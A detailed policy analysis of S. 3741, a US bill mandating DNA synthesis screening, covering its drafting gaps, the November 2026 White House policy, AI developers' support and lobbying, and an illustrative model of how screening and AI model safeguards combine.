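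S. 3741 does not require record-keeping, although the signatories of the June 2026 letter asked for this. Commerce might add the requirement anyway, because auditors could hardly examine past orders without records. Unlike the FRONTIER Act on AI developers, the bill also has no clause on state law, so California's screening law would stand unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal rules. Gammack, whose DNA company supports the bill, warned that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

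S. 3741 never mentions AI. It refers to people's growing ability to design new sequences, but it places no duty on companies whose models might help them, and it does not offer screening in exchange for lighter rules on those models. A person could therefore support the bill whether they want strict rules on AI models or none. The bill's findings call screening a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader biosecurity strategy.

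The rest of the bill concerns that broader strategy. The White House science office would have 90 days to assess federal biosecurity oversight and plan improvements, and NIST would set up a programme to test new safeguards and methods of regulation. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) say the United States still lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks and call the bill a practical first step. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill for setting standards that many leading American companies already meet.

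### Criticisms of the drafting

The most detailed published criticism is The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026), which supports a screening mandate but finds gaps in the one proposed in S. 3741. One gap concerns orders that can be recognized as suspicious only by comparing several companies' records. The bill would require providers to be able to submit information to a shared system, but it says only that Commerce or an independent body "may" maintain that system, so no one would have to build it. Changing "may" to "must" would close most of this gap.

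Another gap concerns benchtop machines, which The Counterfactual says the bill covers only at the point of sale. A manufacturer would check who was buying the machine, but the bill does not clearly require the machine to check what its owner later makes. Commerce might be able to infer such a duty from the general requirement that providers screen for listed sequences, but a manufacturer could challenge that reading in court. Congress would be safer writing the duty into the bill.

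The title's criticism, that the bill does not deal with AI tools that make dangerous sequences harder to recognise, is partly unfair. S. 3741 would direct NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does, and the two-year reviews would let Commerce raise the standard as the tools improved. But the bill does not require providers to adopt better software by a particular date. The problem is also more pressing than it was in January, since Monrad and colleagues wrote in November that advances in AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches.

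Enforcement abroad is another weakness, because China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* proposes an amendment on foreign providers that do not screen.

The bill also authorises no money for the list, the audits or NIST's research, so the agencies would have to use their existing budgets or wait for a separate spending bill. Providers would have no new duties until Commerce finished its regulations. The late replacement of the 2024 framework suggests that the department might miss its deadline, and the bill does not specify what happens if it does.

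These criticisms are requests for a stricter or clearer mandate, not arguments against one, and a committee could address most of them with amendments. It could also correct the enforcement clause, which refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. One would expect a company that objected on any of these grounds to propose better wording.

### What the November policy changed

The White House policy of November 5, 2026 fills some of the same gaps, but only for buyers with federal funding. It is stricter than S. 3741 on machines and records. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a new benchtop machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Screening programs will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI,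 and NIST will test suppliers itself instead of relying on their word.

It also makes compliance a condition of federal payment for purposes of the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that broke the rules could face penalties beyond losing a grant. S. 3741 has a similar purchasing rule for recipients of federal funds, but its penalties apply only to sellers that fail to screen orders or customers.

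The policy will take full effect in October 2027, after a phased introduction. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall told *Science* that machines already in laboratories are a weakness. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding. A later president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

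Passing S. 3741 would not automatically remove the November policy. Commerce's regulations would replace earlier federal guidelines only if they were voluntary, and the policy is compulsory for recipients of federal research money. Suppliers to universities might then have to meet two sets of federal standards, unless the agencies aligned them or Congress rewrote the replacement clause. Legislators drafted that clause ten months before the policy existed.

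The policy may help or hurt the bill's chances. Opponents can say that the executive branch has already dealt with the problem. Supporters can answer that NIST will be building the tests and lists anyway, so extending them to every supplier would cost the government much less than starting from scratch. The policy's preamble helps supporters because it accepts the DNA companies' complaint about rivals that skip safeguards.

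### States and other countries

California's AB 1864 became law in September 2026, putting a legal duty on private suppliers before Congress had done so. The Counterfactual also discusses New York, where the terms and fate of a screening bill are unclear. Abroad, the British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission included a duty to screen in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening*, published before California acted, found that no country had yet enacted a mandate. Hopkins also describes an initiative in New Zealand and argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

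### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

By the end of April 2026, the Senate had taken no recorded action on S. 3741 since its introduction, and Klobuchar was still its only co-sponsor. It is unclear whether the Commerce Committee held a hearing on the bill later that year. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the open letter's signatories asked Congress in June to pass a mandate that session.

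A House bill followed on August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* describes it as a bipartisan measure to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, and says it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, ChinaTalk attributed a House bill to August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and called it narrower than the Senate's; this is probably the same bill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors and committee leaders to reconcile H.R. 10197 with S. 3741, so the two are not exact companions.

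The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposed merged bill would close several of the gaps in S. 3741. It would cover every reseller and sales to foreign customers, and authorise NIST to test screening programs against AI-designed sequences. The group hopes it will be enacted early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Unless the current Congress passes them in its last weeks, both existing bills will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Cotton will be in the minority after the Democrats' victories in November, but that should hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties less than most.

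There is no public record of a named legislator, company or trade group blocking either bill. It is also unclear whether anyone tried to attach S. 3741 to the annual defence bill or another must-pass bill, which is how many small bills become law. Hopkins names congressional gridlock among the obstacles to a mandate. Lack of attention could explain the delay, because most bills die in committee and only two senators backed S. 3741 in the spring. Some members may also have preferred to wait for the overdue White House policy.

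Quiet opposition could also explain why the bills failed to advance, since a lobbyist can privately ask a committee chair to let a bill die, and the chair doesn't have to give a reason. But the bills' failure is not evidence that AI or DNA companies worked against them, or that the companies that endorsed a mandate were insincere. Whether those companies tried to get one passed depends on what they asked legislators to do and how much they spent on lobbying for it.

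## Where AI developers stood on mandatory screening, 2023–2026

AI developers were late to support mandatory screening. Most of the support with a clear date is from 2026, and much of it comes from executives who signed an open letter as individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI have each backed a California mandate, AB 1864, as companies. It is unclear where they and the other large developers stand on S. 3741, the main Senate bill.

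| | Earliest known support for screening | Senior figure backs a mandate | Company backs a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | June 2025, company post | June 2026, letter | September 2026, AB 1864 |
| **Anthropic** | January 2026, Amodei's essay | January 2026, the same essay | By June 2026, AB 1864 |
| **Google DeepMind** | June 2026, letter | June 2026, letter | Unclear |
| **Microsoft** | October 2025, published research | June 2026, letter | Unclear |
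| **Meta** | March 2024, LeCun's personal pledge | June 2026, letter | Unclear |
| **xAI, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Mistral** | Unclear | Unclear; nobody on the letter's first list | Unclear |

Some of the companies marked "unclear" may have supported screening in statements that attracted little attention.

### Support before the letter

In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleagues began a confidential project on AI tools that design proteins. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the tools could rewrite dangerous proteins in forms that DNA companies' screening software failed to recognise. The team worked with outside partners before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The co-authors included James Diggans of Twist Bioscience and Kevin Flyangolts of the screening vendor Aclid, who both signed the June letter with Horvitz.

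The research supports improving screening, but it weakens the case for replacing rules on AI models with screening, because it showed that AI can make screening less effective. A company that only wanted to point regulators towards DNA sellers would have had little reason to publicise that finding. Still, doing research on screening is not the same as supporting a mandate. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI*, published on June 4, 2026, called screening a "critical control point" and said biosecurity concerns were "not a reason to slow innovation". The company also wanted technical and policy safeguards in place before misuse outpaced them. Two Microsoft executives signed the letter, but it is unclear whether the company itself wants a legal duty to screen.

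The other Microsoft signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, had praised universal screening before he joined the company. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he described a plan to connect every DNA synthesizer to a central system that would look for dangerous sequences.

The earliest known support at Meta also came from an individual. The Decoder lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the signatories of the March 2024 scientists' statement that Meta quoted to NTIA. The statement included a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen. LeCun works on AI and probably orders little DNA, so the promise likely had almost no effect on his work.

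In June 2025, OpenAI published a post about preparing for models with stronger abilities in biology, and listed better synthesis screening among the defences it wanted. Most of the post covered safeguards on OpenAI's own models, so the company was presenting screening as an addition to those safeguards.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei supported compulsory screening of gene synthesis and described it as a complement to safeguards on AI systems. He had also asked senators for binding rules on AI models in 2023, so his position is layered control of both models and materials rather than materials-first.

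### The 2025 Action Plan

In early 2025, a year after NTIA's consultation, the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, giving companies another chance to ask for controls on DNA orders. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, among other things. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks, including biological ones. a16z wanted federal leadership and rules aimed at harmful uses, as it did in its other policy documents. It is unclear whether any of the three, or Google, Meta or Microsoft, asked for mandatory screening.

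The Trump administration included mandatory screening in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from providers that check sequences and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. It also called for providers to share information about suspicious customers. Elsewhere, the plan encouraged open-weight models and proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with AI rules the administration considered burdensome.

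This combination was closer to the materials-first position than anything the large AI companies are known to have proposed at the time. It did not fully match that position, because the screening duty applied only to federally funded buyers and the plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for biological risks. It is unclear whether the companies influenced the passage on screening, because what they asked for is not known. Biosecurity institutes had been asking for similar measures for years.

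### What the signatories asked for

The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, two think tanks, published the open letter on June 3, 2026. Its signatories asked legislators to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the equipment that makes them. Makers of synthesis machines would have to check "synthesis requests", which suggests checking what an owner tries to print as well as who bought the machine. If so, the signatories wanted more than S. 3741 clearly requires.

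The signatories also went beyond the bill by asking for record-keeping, arguing that the prospect of being traced would deter misuse. Record-keeping is a sensible response to buyers who split an order into harmless-looking pieces, but it is most useful after an attack. Catching such a buyer beforehand would require comparing records from several companies, and the signatories did not ask for a shared system. They included David Baker, the Nobel-winning protein designer who, with George Church, had proposed repositories of synthesis records.

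The signatories did not specify audits, penalties, a minimum sequence length or a budget for enforcement. Leaving these out made it easier for people who disagree about them to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how strict a mandate the person would accept. Most of the cost to DNA companies would depend on such details.

The signatories wrote that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but that the evidence on present-day threats was "genuinely mixed". The test results alone do not show that a novice could make a pathogen, because answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. The signatories relied more on the trend and on the claim that screening is one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures available. A measure that causes little disruption can be worth having even when the risk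 is uncertain.

The signatories then added that "support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI". This is true of the biosecurity case for screening, which predates chatbots. The statement also allowed people who want strict rules on AI models to sign alongside people who want none. The signatories did not suggest anywhere in the letter that screening would make model rules unnecessary, so an AI company that wanted to use the letter that way would have to make that argument itself.

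The signatories wanted Congress to act that session and create one national standard instead of "a patchwork of conflicting laws". In the same sentence, they invited states to adopt requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Quartz reported the wish for a national standard but not the invitation to states. That invitation is compatible with a single standard if every state copies the same guidelines and those guidelines don't change, but the White House replaced the 2024 framework soon after California adopted it.

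The June 2026 letter welcomed state rules for DNA companies, which matched Anthropic's approach to its own regulation. Amodei had said he preferred a uniform federal approach but backed California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the company's 2024 letter arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate the weapons risks of AI models, before he signed the June 2026 letter. OpenAI has since said it will support state AI laws until Congress acts, so it now treats the two industries more alike.

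### The organisers

The Foundation for American Innovation leans conservative, while the Institute for Progress describes itself as nonpartisan. Four people from the foundation or its advocacy arm signed the call for compulsory screening, as did Alec Stapp, who runs the institute. One of the four was Dean Ball, the early critic of SB 1047, so he was asking for compulsory screening by 2026 at the latest.

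Josh Wentzel, another of the four, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". He hoped the letter would help Congress pass the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. The signatories applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway" but named no bill, so an executive who signed can object to the Senate bill without contradicting the letter. NTI, by contrast, endorsed S. 3741 by name.

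Open Philanthropy has funded the Johns Hopkins center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Institute for Progress. The heads of all three organisations signed the letter, so some of the apparently separate endorsements share a funder. The DNA companies do not share that funder and, as far as is known, neither do the academic critics of AI safety who signed. It is unclear who else funds the two organisers, whether AI companies give to either, and who paid for the letter.

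### Who signed

The list the Foundation for American Innovation published on June 4 had 68 names. Copies of the letter's own website list 20 of them under technology, and 11 of those people worked for AI developers or OpenAI's charitable foundation.

| Affiliation | Technology signatories on June 4 |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI and its foundation** | Sam Altman, Jason Kwon, Wojciech Zaremba, Boaz Barak, Jacob Trefethen |
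| **Google and Google DeepMind** | Demis Hassabis, Pushmeet Kohli |
| **Microsoft and Microsoft AI** | Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Horvitz |
| **Anthropic** | Dario Amodei |
| **Meta** | Alexandr Wang |
| **Open-model researchers and advocates** | Nathan Lambert, Aviya Skowron, Ben Brooks |
| **Y Combinator, founder and former president** | Paul Graham, Geoff Ralston |
| **Others** | Patrick Collison, Martin Hellman, Sayash Kapoor, Peter Diamandis |

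Ten of the 11 signatories from AI developers came from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which keep their leading models closed. Nobody signed for Hugging Face, Mistral, Nvidia, IBM or xAI, and no a16z partner did. If the letter were mainly a commercial defence of open models, open-weight developers would probably have dominated the list, so this counts somewhat against that theory. The evidence is weak, though, because the organisers chose whom to approach and it is unclear whom they asked.

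The letter's signatories included three people from the open-model side: Lambert, who studies and builds open language models; Skowron of EleutherAI; and Brooks, a former head of policy at Stability AI. None of them signed on behalf of a company that releases open-weight models commercially. Brooks called the signatories "unusual bedfellows" and the issue "important and tractable", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). He hoped the letter would spur progress in Congress.

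In 2024 Kapoor and Skowron co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, which advised governments to wait for better evidence before strengthening defences downstream of the model. Two years later both signed the letter supporting a binding measure of that kind, although it described the evidence as mixed. They may have found the newer evidence more worrying, or decided that screening was cheap enough to justify despite the uncertainty. Their support is consistent with their earlier interest in defences outside the model, but it does not commit them to opposing every rule on models.

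Graham founded Y Combinator, which had organised start-ups against SB 1047. Ralston, its former president, now runs the Safe AI Fund. Neither signed as a current head of the firm. Their signatures show that some prominent people from the start-up world accept a mandate, but the signatures are not the alternative that Wiener had asked Y Combinator for.

Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, by contrast, had supported SB 1047. Tristan Harris, who had warned senators about open-weight models, also signed the letter. The signatories, who included Kwon and Ball, did not have to agree on whether California should have regulated frontier developers.

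The signatories who explained why they signed gave reasons that had little to do with protecting AI companies. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote that AI could spread hands-on knowledge that once took researchers years in a laboratory to learn, and called screening a practical way to reduce the growing risk. Diggans told *Wired* that anyone able to synthesize DNA should understand what they are making and for whom. Gammack thought buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. It is unclear what reasons most of the AI executives would give for signing, beyond those in the letter.

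More people signed later. A copy of the website also lists Piers Millett, who heads the biosecurity group IBBIS, and the Center for Genetics and Society counted 85 signatories besides the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 20 names listed under technology had not changed as of June 8. It is unclear whether anyone from the missing companies signed after that.

### OpenAI's stakes in biosecurity start-ups

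OpenAI had invested in companies founded by three of the life-sciences signatories. Kathleen McMahon co-founded Valthos, which makes software for detecting biological threats and adapting treatments to them. OpenAI and two venture capital firms, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, put $30 million into the company in 2025. Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko co-founded Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to prepare defences against pathogens before they appear. OpenAI led its $15 million funding round the same year.

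Including these three founders, eight of the 68 people on the June 4 list worked for OpenAI or its foundation, or had founded a company that OpenAI had funded. The list gives only job titles, so readers of the letter could not have learned this from it. The founders may well have signed out of conviction, since people who start biosecurity companies tend to worry about biological attacks, but their signatures are less independent of OpenAI than they look.

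The investments give OpenAI little direct financial reason to want a mandate. Neither start-up's main business is screening DNA orders, and a mandate that prevented attacks would, if anything, reduce the need for emergency treatments. But both start-ups would gain if governments spent more on biodefence, so the letter's warning about AI and biology helps them indirectly.

The investments also fit a broader argument that society should build defences around AI instead of relying on limits to the models. OpenAI has gone beyond statements by putting its own money into some of these defences. However, it can expect a return on an investment, unlike a donation, and treatments for an outbreak do not stop an attacker from buying DNA. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta has made similar investments, or whether OpenAI's foundation has paid for work on screening.

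### Lobbying and endorsements

Companies that wanted S. 3741 passed could have lobbied for it, and federal disclosures provide a partial record of their lobbying. Companies must list the issues they lobbied on, with bill numbers where practicable, but they report only their total spending, not the amount spent on each issue.

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of the year. It named seven lobbyists and listed contacts with both houses of Congress and the White House. The report lists three bills by number: one on children's online safety, one to set up a commission on the future of the economy, and one on export controls. It also covers the annual defence bill, federal procurement, energy and health care. It does not list S. 3741, though that bill was before the Senate by then and Amodei had just endorsed mandatory screening.

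The omission of S. 3741 means more because the report lists other bills. But broad entries such as AI and national security could cover a conversation about DNA screening, and the quarter ended two months before the open letter. S. 3741 was probably not among Anthropic's main priorities in Congress that winter. In the third quarter of 2025, before the bill existed, the company lobbied on chip exports, public computing for researchers and permits for data centres, according to Legis1.

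Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, which included the month of the letter. This brought its spending for the first half of the year to about $3.5 million, more than in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the issues. The company's lobbyists met officials at the Commerce Department, which would run the screening programme under S. 3741 but also handles export controls, so it is unclear whether they discussed DNA orders.

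OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter, then its highest total, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent more than any other large technology company. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Meta, Google or Microsoft named a screening bill in their disclosures, or whether any AI executive testified in support of one after signing the letter.

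The clearest company endorsements came in California. Anthropic was listed as a supporter of AB 1864 by the June hearing, while the bill could still change or fail in the legislature. OpenAI endorsed it on September 9, after the deadline for legislators to pass it, so the company could influence only the governor. Its endorsement could still matter, because Newsom had vetoed a screening mandate at the same stage in 2021. The bill places duties on DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines, although the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* described it as requiring AI models to follow federal screening standards. Of the four bills OpenAI endorsed that day, it was the only one that would regulate another industry.

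On June 2, the day before the letter came out, OpenAI also published a white paper calling for federal vetting of AI models, including its own. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* called the plan stricter than a recent executive order from President Trump and suggested that OpenAI was trying to appear responsible. Whatever its motive, the timing is evidence against the idea that OpenAI supported screening in June as a substitute for all regulation of models. This is weaker evidence than support for specific legislation would be, because OpenAI could still oppose an actual bill later.

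### Effects in Washington

Within weeks, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, quoted the letter in a June 24 letter of his own to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. He noted that more than 400 days had passed since Trump ordered a revised or new screening framework, and asked when one would appear. He also asked what further powers the office needed from Congress and which agencies were best placed to oversee the sale of synthetic DNA.

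Ossoff's questions went beyond DNA sellers. He asked whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology and whether a new agency should have authority over AI and other emerging technologies. If any AI executive had signed in the hope of limiting the discussion to DNA orders, that executive did not succeed with Ossoff.

He requested answers by July 17. The White House issued its replacement policy in November, but the policy was already long overdue, so it is unclear whether his questions or the open letter hastened it. The House screening bill of August 31 also followed the letter, and it is equally unclear what part, if any, the AI companies played in it.

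## Whether screening and lighter model rules can work as a division of labour

Even if every AI executive who signed the June letter did so to protect a company, screening DNA orders could be the best way to stop a biological attack. Relying on screening and regulating AI models lightly makes sense if screening stops most attempts and stricter model rules would add too little protection to justify their drawbacks.

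### The case for relying on screening

Someone planning an attack can learn from a textbook, a colleague, a chatbot or an open-weight model running offline. No regulator can watch all of these. But an attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to order it or obtain a machine that makes it, and an order gives the seller a name, an address and a sequence to check. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) call synthesis a "choke point" in AI protein design.

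Screening also applies to people who need no help from AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation estimates that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses. The group campaigns for a screening mandate and its figure can only be rough, but a chatbot's refusals would do little to stop anyone with those skills.

Most DNA customers would hardly notice screening. The compliance staff RAND consulted expected companies to flag at most 4 percent of orders, and the Senate bill could give universities faster review. By contrast, a chatbot that refuses questions about viruses hinders students and doctors who will never order DNA.

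The case depends on the attacker needing to buy something. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes them to a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory. A person with that kind of access needs neither a DNA supplier nor a chatbot, so both safeguards would miss them. The comparison therefore applies only to attackers who start without the pathogen.

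### What two imperfect safeguards add up to

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people each ask an AI model for help with a biological weapon and then try to order the DNA. Safeguards on the model stop half of them, and screening stops nine in ten of those who reach a supplier. If the two safeguards fail independently, 50 people get past the model and five of those also get past screening. Screening alone would let ten people through, and model safeguards alone would let 50 through.

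On these numbers, screening accounts for most of the prevented attempts, as the materials-first position would predict, but model safeguards still halve the number who get through. Whether preventing five attempts in 100 is worth the burden on AI developers depends on how many people try and how much harm a successful attack would do. A study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites found that biological attacks made up 0.02 percent of past terrorist attacks, but one that started a pandemic could kill more people than all the others combined.

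The 5 percent figure depends heavily on the two safeguards failing independently, which is doubtful. Suppose 20 of the 100 people are skilled and more likely than the rest to get past both. Nine in ten of them get past the model, and four in ten would get past screening. Among the other 80, four in ten get past the model, but only one in 40 would get past screening. The model still stops 50 people overall and screening still stops 90, but about eight people now pass both. Model safeguards therefore prevent about two attacks instead of five, because most of the people they stop would have failed screening anyway.

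This kind of correlation strengthens the argument for lighter model rules. In the extreme case, where everyone who can get past screening can also get past the model's safeguards, those safeguards stop no one whom screening would have missed. Open-weight models also strengthen the argument. If half of the people whom a closed model turns away switch to an open one, the model safeguards stop 25 people instead of 50, and 7.5 in 100 get through on average.

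A different kind of dependence has the opposite effect. AI may make screening less reliable, so the share of buyers it stops depends partly on what help the models give. If screening stops only eight in ten buyers who have AI help, 20 people get through with screening alone and ten with both safeguards, so model safeguards now prevent ten attacks.

Suppliers that do not screen affect the result most. If one order in five goes to such a supplier, screening alone lets through all 20 of the 100 buyers who use one and eight of the other 80, or 28 in total. If attackers look for these suppliers and half of them find one, 55 get through.

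| Assumption | Get through with screening alone, per 100 | Get through with both | Prevented by model safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent failures** | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Skilled attackers tend to beat both** | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| **Half of those refused switch to an open model** | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| **AI help cuts screening's success to 80%** | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **One order in five goes to an unscreened supplier** | 28 | 14 | 14 |
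| **Half of orders go to unscreened suppliers** | 55 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

All of these figures are invented, and someone who got past both safeguards would still be far from making a weapon. But whatever the exact numbers, safeguards on models are worth more when screening has more gaps.

### How well the software works

The nine-in-ten figure would have to come from two checks, one on the sequence and one on the customer. If the first caught 80 percent of attackers and the second caught half of the rest, together they would stop 90 percent. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes customer screening as an independent safeguard, but not a substitute for checking the sequence. In practice, the same company carries out both checks, and a company that is careless about sequences may well be careless about customers.

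The best evidence on sequence screening comes from a Microsoft project on dangerous proteins that AI had rewritten to escape suppliers' screening tools. The team worked with the tools' makers on patches. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that the patched tools detected an average of 97 percent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals. That result is impressive, but the researchers used only computer measures to judge which versions were likely to work. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the proteins would have been dangerous, or whether the 3 percent that were missed include dangerous ones. The figure is also an average across tools, and the patch doesn't help suppliers that haven't installed it.

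A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched tools on shorter pieces of the altered sequences. Without further changes, two performed robustly on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which is better than the federal framework's standard. The other two improved after upgrades. The researchers still called for new approaches to screening because AI design tools keep changing.

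CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will fail against future AI designs. Looking for resemblance to known hazards can also flag harmless genes from a regulated organism. The new approaches would instead try to predict what a sequence does.

Experts disagree about how soon this will become a serious danger. Martin Pacesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, told *Nature* he worries that AI could produce deadly toxins that would be almost impossible to detect. A 2025 National Academies report found that substantial barriers still prevented people from using AI to design a pandemic pathogen from scratch. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* reports both views, which are compatible because a toxin can be a single protein, whereas a pandemic virus has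 to infect people, multiply in them and spread. Screening may therefore become unreliable for toxins well before it does for pandemic viruses.

### How well suppliers use it

Good screening software helps only if suppliers use it and act on the results. In May 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* gives these results along with the consortium's reply that the test was misleading. The consortium said that the suppliers knew the orders came from people linked to well-known MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly.

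The reply is partly right. A supplier that knows it is dealing with an established laboratory has a reason to ship, and it might have refused an attacker without such a connection. The test therefore does not show that 95 percent of attackers would succeed. But it does count against assuming that nine in ten would fail, especially if an established institution's name can be enough to get an order shipped, because an attacker might work at such an institution.

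Americans for Responsible Innovation cites other tests with similar results, in which several American companies shipped pieces of select agent viruses without asking the buyer any questions. It also quotes Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, as saying that the vast majority of DNA companies are "good actors" but some are not. Twist competes with those companies, so Leproust has an interest in saying this, but the tests support her claim.

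A mandate could improve on all of these results, since the companies tested were under no general legal duty to screen. The tests measured voluntary screening, so they are not a fair forecast of what audited, compulsory screening would achieve. They do show how much the industry has to improve before screening could provide most of the protection.

The Institute for Progress's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of companies screen both orders and customers. The institute, which helped organise the June letter, calls compulsory screening the most important step but "just one part" of the defences needed. Because the goal counts companies rather than orders, the share of ordinary orders that escape screening could be far below a fifth if the remaining companies are small. But attackers could seek out those companies, so the share of their orders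 that escape could be far above a fifth. The institute also wants policies and disclosures to make it hard for bad actors to tell where the weak points are. That would help keep the attackers' share down, although it is hard to reconcile with public lists of approved suppliers, which honest customers need.

Benchtop machines are a separate problem because their owners may never place another order that a supplier can check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of defences against misuse, argues that the machines need built-in screening that owners cannot tamper with, along with secure user authorisation, audits and regular updates. The White House policy of November 2026 requires something similar for new machines, but only where federal money is involved, and the Senate bill may not clearly require it at all. In the calculation, a machine without built-in screening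 counts as a supplier outside the mandate.

### How well model safeguards work

Even less evidence supports the figure for model safeguards. It is unclear what share of people with dangerous intentions any developer's safeguards stop, because developers see only the attempts they detect, and outside testers are not real attackers. The scientists who got round Anthropic's biosecurity safeguards showed that such safeguards can fail. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The New York Times* reported in 2026 that experts had found publicly available models that could provide information on making and spreading biological weapons.

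The problem is worse for open-weight models, as the retraining of Evo on viral data showed. CSIS counts the Evo series among the few biological design tools that have any such safeguards. Design tools can help produce the altered sequences that are hardest for sequence screening to catch, so a user whose tool has no safeguards is also more likely to face a weaker check at the supplier.

Safeguards on a model are also useful only to the extent that the model would otherwise help an attacker, so refusing to help beginners prevents very little if AI gives them no real advantage. The two 2024 experiments found no significant benefit from chatbots in planning an attack on paper. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested novices on laboratory work, and 5.2 percent of those with AI assistance succeeded on its main endpoint, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

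That trial is the best experimental support for lighter model rules, but success was so rare in both groups that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and it tested beginners, whereas trained biologists might gain more from the same help. The low success rates also suggest that laboratory skill is a third barrier, which neither DNA suppliers nor AI developers provide. The Belfer Center likewise lists trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing among the obstacles attackers still face. If AI weakens the skill barrier by coaching people through laboratory work, DNA suppliers will be screening more buyers who know what to do with the DNA.

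According to WinBuzzer, Anthropic put tighter controls on Claude 4 in 2025 after its tests raised the possibility that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, without being certain that it could. No law required this, which is relevant to how much a law would add.

### What lighter rules would give up

The practical question is whether the law should require developers to have safeguards, since few people propose removing them. The benefit of a legal duty is only what it adds to what companies would do anyway. Suppose voluntary safeguards stop 40 of every 100 attempts and a legal duty would raise that to 50. If screening stops nine in ten of the remaining attempts, the duty prevents one more attack per 100 attempts. If one order in five goes to a supplier that doesn't screen, the duty prevents about three.

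These are small numbers, and an opponent of model rules could fairly ask whether they justify the burden on every developer and user. But the calculation assumes that voluntary safeguards stay as they are. The Belfer Center argues that the present system depends too much on voluntary restraint, because companies set their own standards under competitive pressure. Suppose a developer under that pressure let its safeguards weaken until they stopped only ten attempts instead of 40. A rule that held the figure at 50 would then prevent four attacks with good screening and about 11 with leaky screening. Much of a rule's value may lie in preventing such a decline, and that value would not show up in a comparison with today's practice.

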